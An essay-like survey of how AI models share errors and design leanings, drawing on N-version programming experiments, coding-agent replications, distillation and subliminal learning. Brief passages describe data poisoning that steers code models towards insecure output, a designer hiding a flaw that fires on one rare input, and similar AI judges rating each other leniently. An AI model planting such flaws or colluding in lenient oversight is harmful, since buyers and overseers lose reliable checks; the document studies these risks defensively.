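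Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, highlights the *all-fail rate*, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. No method that chooses among the models' answers can score higher than 100 percent minus this rate. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on questions from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 had usable results on 330 questions, and on 17 of these (5.2 percent), every model was wrong.

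To test whether pairwise correlations could have predicted that all 67 AI models would fail together on 17 questions, Chen built a statistical model in which each AI model has a hidden score on every question and answers wrongly when the score falls below a threshold. Chen set the correlations between scores so that each pair failed together about as often as in the data. In simulations, all 67 failed together 2.3 percent of the time, or on about eight questions. Chen attributes the difference to a few questions that all the models get wrong together, a pattern that no set of pairwise figures can capture.

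With only seventeen events, the 95 percent confidence interval for the all-fail rate runs from 3.0 to 8.1 percent, so the excess over 2.3 percent is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The estimate also depends on the type of correlation used. Chen originally relied on a cruder calculation, which made the gap look like a factor of 32.

Faulty grading could also contribute to the all-fail rate. If a reference answer is wrong, or the grading program can't recognise a correct answer in an unusual form, every model appears to fail. An earlier grader misstated one model's accuracy by 26 points before Chen replaced it. The best model in the pool scored only 83.6 percent on the mathematics questions, and Chen left out extended-reasoning variants, so the all-fail rate may be lower for the systems people would choose as designers.

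A smaller programming test is closer to design work. It is also less open to the grading objection, because Chen kept only problems whose reference solution passed the grader. Eighteen models attempted 63 hard problems, and all of them failed on the same five. The form of a question also matters a great deal. When 79 graduate-level science questions came with a list of options, at least one model answered each correctly. When 18 models had to write their own answers to the same questions, all of them failed on ten. A model can guess correctly from a list, but an AI designer has no list to choose from, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often designers would all fail.

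It is of little use that all the models rarely fail together if nobody can tell which answer is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one model gave the right answer for 98.4 percent of the multiple-choice questions. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. When models were wrong on the same question, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so the wrong answer often won the vote.

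### From failures to leans

The same algebra applies to choices that no test settles. Littlewood and Miller treated a development method as a sequence of decisions, and showed that designers who decide differently are likely to produce versions that behave differently. For the invented electric utility, let *p*(*x*) be the chance that the first designer makes the plant in job *x* pause during a voltage dip, and *q*(*x*) the chance that the second does. The probability that both choose the pause is E[*p*] × E[*q*] + Cov(*p*, *q*).

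But the covariance no longer measures how much the second designer dilutes the first one's lean, which is what the buyer cares about. If each designer picks the pause nine times in ten, whatever the job, their choices are statistically independent and the covariance is zero, yet the second designer has the same lean as the first.

A positive covariance is not necessarily bad either, because two designers that make the same choice may both be right. For example, a pause may suit plants on one part of the grid and not on another, and both designers may have noticed this. That differs from two versions failing on the same input, which nobody wants.

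The biggest difference is that a shared lean is harder to detect than a shared fault. A fault produces a wrong output, which a test or an accident can reveal, and engineers can then check whether other versions have the same fault. Chen could count the questions that every model got wrong because each had an answer key, but there is no key for a choice between two acceptable answers. If both designers lean towards the pause, their designs for the same plant will usually agree, and a utility that uses the second designer's record as its baseline will mistake the first designer's lean for normal engineering practice.

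## Experiments with separately written programs

Most of the evidence about separately made designs concerns shared faults, which are easier to detect than shared leanings. In the usual experiment, many programmers independently write a program from the same specification, and researchers run all the programs on the same inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates N-version programming to 1978 and notes that N versions cost about N times as much as one, which kept the early experiments small.

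### Twenty-seven programs from two universities

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a large experiment that tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The program checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and produces 241 true-or-false values, one of which is the launch decision. The students could consult any reference book but not one another.

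Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to fix ambiguities that an earlier experiment had exposed. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests differed for each program, because a common set might have filtered the same faults out of all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output values was wrong.

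The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. To see whether chance could explain this, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate *P*, the probability that two or more would fail on the same input if failures were independent. With *K* joint failures among *n* inputs, their test statistic was

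z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

The test statistic is the number of standard deviations by which the observed count of shared failures exceeds the count expected if the programs failed independently. A value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level, and the actual value was 100.51. That value implies that independent programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs, a tenth of the number observed.

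Students at different universities made the same mistakes. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. When asked in a questionnaire which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. The most experienced real-time programmer among them, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others.

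Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is valid in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but other students tested for only one of the two. Two programs with this fault failed on 231 and 37 inputs, and the 231 included all 37.

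In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that students' programs sometimes failed on the same inputs even though the students had made apparently different errors. This happened because certain special cases cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. A buyer therefore can't establish that two designers fail independently by comparing lists of their mistakes. They also suggested that minor changes to the students' working conditions would not have made much difference.

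### The dispute over the method

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had said the method's "fundamental conjecture" was that separate programming efforts would rarely produce similar errors at the same point. Avizienis and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected that Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment had not really used the method. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a development process with diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules to isolate the teams, and the critics argued that by this standard the experiment had measured casual classroom programming.

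Around 1990, Knight and Leveson answered the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics had pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages, where the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that they could find no sign that anyone had tested those programs for independence, and that faults need not be identical to cause joint failures. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group that included Kelly had tested 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

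The critics also thought that a six-page specification left too little room for diversity, compared with 64 pages in the UCLA experiment. According to Knight and Leveson, the longer document was mostly instructions for solving the problem. It prescribed algorithms and required the programs to output intermediate results for comparison, which left the teams fewer decisions. Similarly, when a buyer of AI designs settles a choice in the specification, no designer can influence that choice, but the designs also have one less way to differ, and if the prescribed answer is wrong, every design will be wrong.

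Joseph objected to the definition of failure. If most versions give different wrong answers, the voter can see that they disagree, so Joseph counted a system as wrong only when versions make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has also failed. Who is right depends on whether stopping is safe. On Swedish railways, signals turned red when two programs disagreed, but a flight control system can't safely stop.

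The reply is convincing on the central point, because none of the critics had shown that a stricter method produces independent failures. The critics may still have been right that method matters. Almeida and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Cai, Lyu and Vouk in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner development process greatly reduced coincident failures. Knight and Leveson's conclusion was also narrower than many people remember. They rejected independence for one particular problem and said that using more versions might still achieve the required reliability.

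Experiments like these can refute independence but can hardly establish it for the most critical systems. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by NASA's Butler and Finelli, makes this argument about software that must almost never fail. American aviation rules, as Knight and Leveson explain them, allow a critical system about one failure per billion hours of operation. Observing a single system for that long would take more than 100,000 years.

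### Whether voting helps anyway

Versions that don't fail independently may still be worth having. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several ordinary versions with a vote are more reliable than one version built to the best current standard, and are cost-effective in the long run where failure is expensive. The argument rests on comparing the factor by which voting reduces failures with the factor by which a single version's reliability improves if it receives the whole budget.

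The 1986 data provide an estimate of the first ratio. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated that single programs failed on an average of 698 inputs in a million, while votes among three programs failed on an average of 37, or 19 times fewer. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, voting would have reduced failures by a factor of more than 600 if the programs had failed independently.

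Even that gain came partly from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for about half of all the failures in the experiment. When Littlewood and colleagues removed it, the average for single programs fell to 354 in a million, but the average for votes fell only from 37 to 32, so the ratio between them dropped from 19 to 11.

Littlewood and colleagues also questioned Hatton's assumption that voting helps more as the versions improve. As they removed more of the worst programs from the 1986 data, the ratio eventually rose, as Hatton expected. But in the NASA experiment, which simulated six operating conditions, the ratio ranged from 2 to 64 and tended to be lower when the versions were more reliable. As AI designers improve, a second designer could therefore become more or less valuable.

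### The same specification given to coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, three researchers repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools and asked each for a program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Twelve attempts produced no program, five programs crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong answer in the 200-test screen. The researchers ran the remaining 48 on a million inputs.

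Of these programs, 27 never failed, a much higher share than among the students' programs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 would be expected if failures were independent. The test statistic was 29.2. In 210 pairs, both programs failed at least once, and in 121 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The programs came from different coding tools in 87 of the 121 pairs and were written in different languages in 81.

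The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so the program has to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead found the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake may report that the points don't fit when they do.

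The researchers trace most of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Ambiguity seems to explain a smaller fault, in which two reasonable ways of measuring an angle gave different answers after rounding. The circle mistake looks more like a simple error, because it is fairly clear what it means for three points to fit inside a circle. Knight and Leveson had likewise blamed their students' shared faults on weak geometry and numerical analysis rather than on the specification.

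### Where the gain from voting came from

Voting again reduced the number of failures. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, and votes among three programs failed on an average of 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But one program failed on 10,469 inputs, which is 56 percent of all the failures by single programs, so the average doesn't represent a typical program well.

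A reconstruction from the published totals suggests where the gain came from. Suppose that 18 of the 48 programs, including the worst one, all fail on the same 419 inputs. A vote among three is wrong on those inputs if at least two of the three programs come from the 18. There are 153 ways to choose two of the 18 and 30 ways to add one of the other programs, which makes 4,590 groups. Another 816 groups consist entirely of programs from the 18. That is 5,406 groups in all, each failing on 419 inputs, and the average over all 17,296 groups is

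5,406 × 419 / 17,296 ≈ 131.0

Suppose also that two other programs share 10 different failing inputs. The reconstruction then gives 429 joint failures, an average of 130.99 failures per group and 11,844 groups that never fail, all of which match the published figures exactly. It also accounts for the 121 pairs with identical failures if 16 of the 18 programs fail only on the 419 inputs, since those 16 make 120 pairs and the two other programs make one more. The researchers have released the programs, so anyone could check the pattern by running them.

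On this reconstruction, the averages break down as follows.

| Source of failures | Average per single program | Average per vote among three |
|---|---|---|
| The 419 shared inputs | 157.1 | 131.0 |
| The worst program's other failures | 209.4 | 0 |
| Everything else | 20.9 | 0.03 |
| Total | 387.4 | 131.0 |

About 82 percent of the improvement came from outvoting a single bad program. Voting did little about a fault that many programs shared. That fault affected 37.5 percent of single programs and still determined the result of the vote in 31 percent of groups of three. Without the worst program, single programs would average about 173 failures and groups of three about 123, a reduction of 29 percent instead of 66. Larger groups would reduce the shared fault's effect only slowly, since it would still determine the result in about 27 percent of groups of five.

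Including the worst program also makes the failures look closer to independent than they are. It fails so often that it accounts for most of the 115 joint failures expected by chance. Without it, about 31 would be expected but 429 would still occur, so the ratio of observed to expected joint failures would rise from under 4 to about 14.

More testing could have achieved much of what voting did. A program that fails on 10,469 inputs in a million has about a 12 percent chance of passing 200 random tests, and almost no chance of passing 1,000. Running 10,000 tests would have had about a 98 percent chance of catching each program with the shared fault. But every test needs a trusted answer, which the researchers got from a reference program. Voting doesn't need a reference program, and it still works on inputs that first come up after the design is in use. It is therefore more useful to a buyer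 who can't reliably check a single design.

Choosing OpenAI's Codex as the designer would have worked even better, because all 11 of its programs that passed the screen ran without failure. But a buyer could not have learned this in advance from 200 tests, and one specification is not enough to show that Codex is generally the safest choice.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* covers many more problems. It tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts at each combination. The researchers discarded the roughly 41 percent of programs that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated votes among groups of three and five of the remaining programs. A vote counted as reliable only if the majority passed every test for the problem.

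To measure the value of voting, they divided the gain it produced by the gain it would have produced under independence:

effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of its members)

An effectiveness of 1 means voting did as well as it would have if the versions had failed independently, and 0 means voting added nothing. The table gives the effectiveness of voting among versions that share a given characteristic and among versions that differ in it.

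| Votes among programs from | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Changing the model mattered most. Asking one model for several versions produced only about a quarter of the gain that independent versions would have given, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. Some pairs of models did much better than average, such as GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash, where groups of five drawn from the two reached 0.69.

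Voting raised average reliability only slightly, from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 for a vote among three and 0.91 for a vote among five. The most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, slightly below GPT-OSS alone at 0.98. As in the interceptor experiment, a buyer who knew which model was best would have done at least as well by using it alone.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same underlying mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged on it. Unlike in the 1986 experiment, where different mistakes caused programs to fail together, a shared mistake here produced failures that looked unrelated. Even a record of which tests each designer fails can therefore make two designers seem more different than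 they are.

None of the twelve models was among the largest available. The problems date from 2021, so some may have appeared in the models' training data. The researchers argue that short, clearly specified problems are a best case for independence, because larger projects add ambiguity that could mislead every model. Larger projects may lead to more shared misunderstandings, but they also offer more ways to solve the problem, and the experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

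### Pairing human and AI programs

Almeida and colleagues compared programs written by 14 AI models in C, C++, Java and Pascal with programs that people had submitted to an online judge, a website that automatically checks solutions to programming problems. The human programs date from before AI coding tools were common, so no AI system had influenced them.

This experiment used pairs of programs instead of votes. A pair failed on an input only if both programs failed on it, so the results apply only if something else can pick out the correct answer when the two disagree. The measure of improvement is the average failure rate of single programs, *p*, divided by the average failure rate of pairs. If the programs failed independently, this ratio would be 1/*p*.

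To compare sources of equal quality, Almeida and colleagues discarded the least reliable programs until the average failure rate reached a chosen level. The table gives results for two of their three problems. In the first, a program must find the longest number sequence that a simple rule produces from any starting value in a given range. In the second, it must determine whether one number divides the factorial of another.

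| Problem and average failure rate | Human pairs | AI pairs | Mixed pairs | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence, 1 in 10,000 | 168 times | 3,345 times | 6,342 times | 10,000 times |
| Factorial division, 1 in 100,000 | 212 times | 119 times | 407 times | 100,000 times |

Mixed pairs did best in both cases, but they came close to failing independently in only one. For some groups of programs on the sequence problem, mixed pairs failed together less often than independent programs would. Littlewood and Miller's theory allows this negative covariance, but earlier researchers had rarely found it.

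The largest improvements are the least trustworthy because, once most of the unreliable programs are removed, the result depends on the few remaining failures, and a single type of fault can dominate it. Pairing human programs with those from small open models gave a more than 2.9-million-fold improvement on the sequence problem. Almeida and colleagues call this figure deceptive because nearly all the reliability came from the human program. Before any unreliable programs were removed, mixed pairs improved on single programs by only about 2, 8 and 15 times on the three problems. That comparison included only models with an adjustable randomness setting.

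The results by input show that human and AI programs can differ on one specific kind of input. On 3,725 of the 5,000 inputs to the sequence problem, about 43 percent of the human programs failed, but only 2.5 percent of those from commercial AI models did. Each input gives two numbers that mark the ends of a range, and the larger number comes first in exactly 3,725 of them. The hard inputs are therefore very probably the ones in reverse order. A program that counts upward from the first number to the second fails on these because it never starts counting. The commercial models may have learned about this well-known trap from online discussions of the problem. If so, their advantage here is weak evidence of how their failures would differ from people's on a new problem.

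Almeida and colleagues also found large benefits from pairing AI programs in different languages. This conflicts with the interceptor experiment, where programs in different languages had identical failures, and with the 224 problems, where changing the language helped only modestly. Their three short problems are too few to outweigh those results. It is also unclear whether a human designer would still add as much diversity today, since many programmers now write code with help from the same AI models.

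### Choices with several right answers

All these experiments score a program only as right or wrong, so they don't record leanings that break no specification. The study that tested twelve models on 224 problems first removed six other problems because they allowed several valid outputs. The interceptor experiment with coding agents had 761 pairs of programs in different languages. In 615 of those pairs, at least one program never failed, so a correlation couldn't be calculated, and the results show nothing about any habits those pairs shared.

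The six discarded problems would be a good place to start measuring the models' leanings. Researchers could ask each model to solve them many times and record which of the valid outputs it produces. They could then compare the models on choices with more than one correct answer, using nearly the same method as for comparing failures.

The experiments also did not test for deliberate shared failures, since neither the students nor the coding agents had any evident reason to make their programs fail together. Random tests are a poor way to find deliberate flaws. A designer could write a program that fails only when one input has a particular 64-bit value, and a million random tests would have about a one in 18 trillion chance of including that value.

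## Why AI models from different developers resemble one another

The third premise in the case for several designers is that a second designer would settle open choices differently from the first. Experiments on failures give some reason to doubt this, because hard problems mislead separate designers in the same way. AI models also resemble one another because of their *shared lineage*, meaning the training data, base weights, teacher models or training methods that two models have in common.

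### What changes with the vendor

Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems in a software project can share. Switching to another vendor's model changes one of them and part of another.

| What two systems can share | Does a new vendor change it? |
|---|---|
| Training data, such as public code and documentation | Usually not |
| Model lineage: base weights, teacher model, architecture | Partly |
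| Training procedure, including feedback and evaluations | Yes |
| Agent software, standing instructions and reference sources | No |
| Method of checking: a learned model, a fixed analysis or a proof | No |
| What the check compares a design with: the model's own expectation, the specification or the real need | No |

Public text and code are the hardest source of resemblance to avoid, because every large developer trains on much of the same material. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62 percent of the programs had security flaws, and the models differed only slightly and made broadly the same errors. Shared data can also be used to steer models deliberately. In research that Ghanem cites, a handful of crafted training files pushed a code-completion model towards insecure suggestions. An attacker who planted such files in public code could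 influence several developers' models at once, and a buyer who compared those models might miss the tampering because they would agree.

Many companies build products by adjusting another developer's published *weights*, which are the numbers a model learned in training. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97 percent of the multiple-choice questions both got wrong. Such agreement is unsurprising between closely related models, but a model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87 percent of such questions, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A buyer who licensed both would have gained almost no independence from using two suppliers, at least on those questions.

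Developers also train their models on ratings of sample answers and test them on many of the same public benchmarks. A new vendor's training procedure may differ from the others, but its models may still turn out similar if every procedure rewards similar answers. The evidence for this is limited. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and their preliminary analysis suggests that the trend is stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

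Agent software is the easiest item on the list to vary. Two models that run in the same coding tool, with the same instructions and reference documents, can both repeat the same configuration error in everything they build. The software may also affect a model's leanings, as it seemed to for two of the models in the VIBench tests.

### Learning from a rival's outputs

In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. A company's large and small models may therefore be more closely related than their names suggest.

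The strongest evidence of distillation between companies comes from developers' and researchers' own accounts. Elon Musk admitted in court in 2026 that xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models, Semafor reported. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, gives several published examples. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. In a later project with the delivery company Meituan, researchers from the same university had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating agents on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. A student model trained this way may learn how its teacher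 divides up a programming job, a choice that specifications usually leave open.

The alleged distillation is on a much larger scale but is harder to check. Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation in September 2026, according to Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. China's Ministry of Commerce denies that Chinese companies have distilled American models but calls distillation widespread in both countries, as the Georgetown research centre CSET notes in its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

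People also disagree about how much distillation achieves. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several. For a buyer of designs, the question is whether distillation makes a student model's design choices more like its teacher's, and nobody seems to have measured this. The agreement on tools that Amplifying found among models from Anthropic, Moonshot and Z.ai could come from shared training data as easily as from distillation. A better test would compare a model's design choices before and after training on another model's designs.

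### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can transmit a trait even when nobody could find it by reading the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. In their main experiment, a teacher model instructed to love owls continued sequences of numbers. The researchers discarded any answer that contained anything else, then trained a student on the numbers. The student developed a preference for owls too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect also occurs when the teacher writes code. A designer might therefore inherit a trait from another designer's programs even after someone had removed every visible sign of it.

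The effect is strongest when student and teacher start from the same base model, and Blank and colleagues offer an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Learning to reproduce those numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. Because the student started with the same weights, this shift produces a preference for owls in the student too. A different base model represents concepts differently, so the numbers don't produce the same preference.

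Subliminal learning also depends on the details of training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers when its standing instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13.0 percent when it had no instructions, compared with 8.9 percent before training. The researchers attribute the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less computation than full training but can change a model in only a few directions.

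*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. It too found a large difference between methods: after training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student model named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time with the most restricted LoRA adapter and 3 percent of the time with unrestricted training. But penalties that limit how far training moves a model also strengthened the effect, and so did more data. The effect therefore doesn't seem peculiar to LoRA, and a developer with enough data might produce it by ordinary training.

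Some hidden preferences cross between different base models. In one variant of the experiment, the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of writing numbers, and people and AI judges can often find faint traces of the preference in its answers. Feng and colleagues also observed weak transfer between base models in their own experiments.

Common base weights are therefore a particular concern for a buyer who fears deliberate steering, since a hidden aim might survive even careful filtering of the training data. An unintended lean can spread without common base weights, through behavior that is visible in the training data. If the invented utility trained a new designer on its existing controllers, nine in ten of which pause during a voltage dip, the pause would appear openly in most of the examples.

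### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured resemblance mostly by comparing models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. These measurements depend on how much agreement is expected by chance, which researchers calculate in different ways.

Kim and colleagues took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, pairs matched 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would match a third of the time. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, pairs matched 42.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 12.7 percent for random picks.

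More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate, the figure rises to about 74 percent. Having the same developer adds only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face data, having the same developer adds 6.6 points, while the same gain in accuracy adds 5. A buyer who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore gain little independence by using different companies.

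Goel and colleagues included the questions that models got right. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. Suppose two models each answer 70 percent of ten-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent and pick the same wrong option on 0.3 × 0.3 / 9 = 1 percent, so they would agree on 50 percent. If they instead agree on 70 percent, κ is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The full version of κ also accounts for how confident each model is in every option. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers and found that κ rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the rise.

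Similar models also judge one another leniently. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's written answers correct and 67 percent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. An AI designer that reviews another's work may likewise overlook the habits they share.

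Both chance corrections treat every wrong option as equally likely to be chosen, but some wrong answers are tempting, and unrelated models might both pick them. Tieman and Markou allow for this by using the other 36 of their 38 models to estimate, for each pair, how often two wrong answers to the same question match. If two models are each wrong 30 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 18 percent of the questions that at least one gets wrong (0.09 / 0.51). If wrong answers match half the time, the two models would give the same wrong answer by chance on about 9 percent of those questions, and only agreement above that counts as excess.

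The shared-error figures given earlier, 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text patterns and 0.086 for the least similar, already include this correction. Pairs with more similar text patterns tended to share more errors on all ten benchmarks, even after Tieman and Markou allowed for ability. But the correction may remove too much. If all 38 models learned the same misconception from the same websites, the 36 models outside any given pair would show it too, and the calculation would treat it as another tempting answer. The results therefore show that some pairs are more alike than others, but they may understate how alike all the models are.

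### Questions with many good answers

A lean is a tendency to favor some acceptable answers over others, so open-ended questions test for it more directly than wrong answers do. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, China's DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used some of the same phrases.

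These scores are not properly corrected for chance. Answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues offer this only as a guide to the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer comparison, using answers to the same question that express different ideas. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent passed 0.8, the threshold for calling answers convergent. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in a similar style. This does not explain all of it, because pairs in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often.

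Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label what time was compared to in 750 metaphors from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. In 80.5 percent of the metaphors, it was a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics, but this is still a clear example of a tendency shared by three companies' models. Nobody gave the same task to people, so it is unclear how much of the tendency comes from AI training and how much from the English language.

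A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring cumulative influence. Each firm had a randomly chosen language model rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interviews (0.75²⁰). With the models, about 20 percent received none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates, so shared bias doesn't account for the whole gap. Still, the firms turned away many of the same people despite drawing on 20 models from five companies.

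### How many designers a buyer really has

Buyers also have few developers to choose from. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A buyer willing to accept somewhat weaker models could add xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. That makes nine developers, or five for a utility that can't use Chinese suppliers. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the leaders by some months, though the gap varies by skill. In September 2026, as Ruberry reports, Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Claude Mythos at hacking.

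Nine developers don't amount to nine independent designers. Suppose the errors of *n* designers are equally variable and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* times the variance of a single designer. For *m* independent designers the factor would be 1/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of designers*:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Four designers with a correlation of 0.5 count as 4/2.5, or 1.6.

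| Designers | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 1.60 | 1.36 |
| 8 | 3.33 | 1.78 | 1.44 |
| No limit | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.54 |

The effective number of independent designers is slightly higher for two designers with a correlation of 0.2 than for four with a correlation of 0.5. It never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, however many designers the buyer adds.

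*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough estimate of ρ. It tested chatbots from five companies on 500 everyday calculation problems and found error correlations of about 0.40 to 0.65. At those values, five models are equivalent to between 1.4 and 1.9 independent designers. The correlation could be quite different for a current model designing equipment, because the chatbots were free versions from October 2025 that solved only 45 to 63 percent of the problems, and about a third of their errors involved rounding.

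The formula describes how errors average out, but it doesn't give the chance that every designer fails at once. Chen's all-fail rate showed that pairwise figures can't determine that chance. A buyer also can't use the 60 percent from Helm as ρ, because it is a rate of matching answers, not a correlation.

Each designer's lean has a part that all the designers share and a part of its own. The formula shows that dividing the work evenly among more designers averages out the individual parts but leaves the shared part unchanged. If ρ is 0.5, using four designers reduces the standard deviation of the overall lean by only 21 percent, whereas four independent designers would halve it.

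### Finding designers that differ more

Because of the 1/ρ limit, a buyer may gain more by adding a less similar designer than by adding another similar one, though the less similar designer is usually somewhat less capable.

Older models are the cheapest option. In data from Kim et al. and Goel et al., less accurate models made less similar mistakes. A model older than most of the AI-written text now online has presumably also learned less from its rivals' output. But its independence may not make up for its extra errors, as in the earlier example of an unrelated but weaker second designer. An older model is more useful for diluting a lean, provided its designs meet the acceptance criteria.

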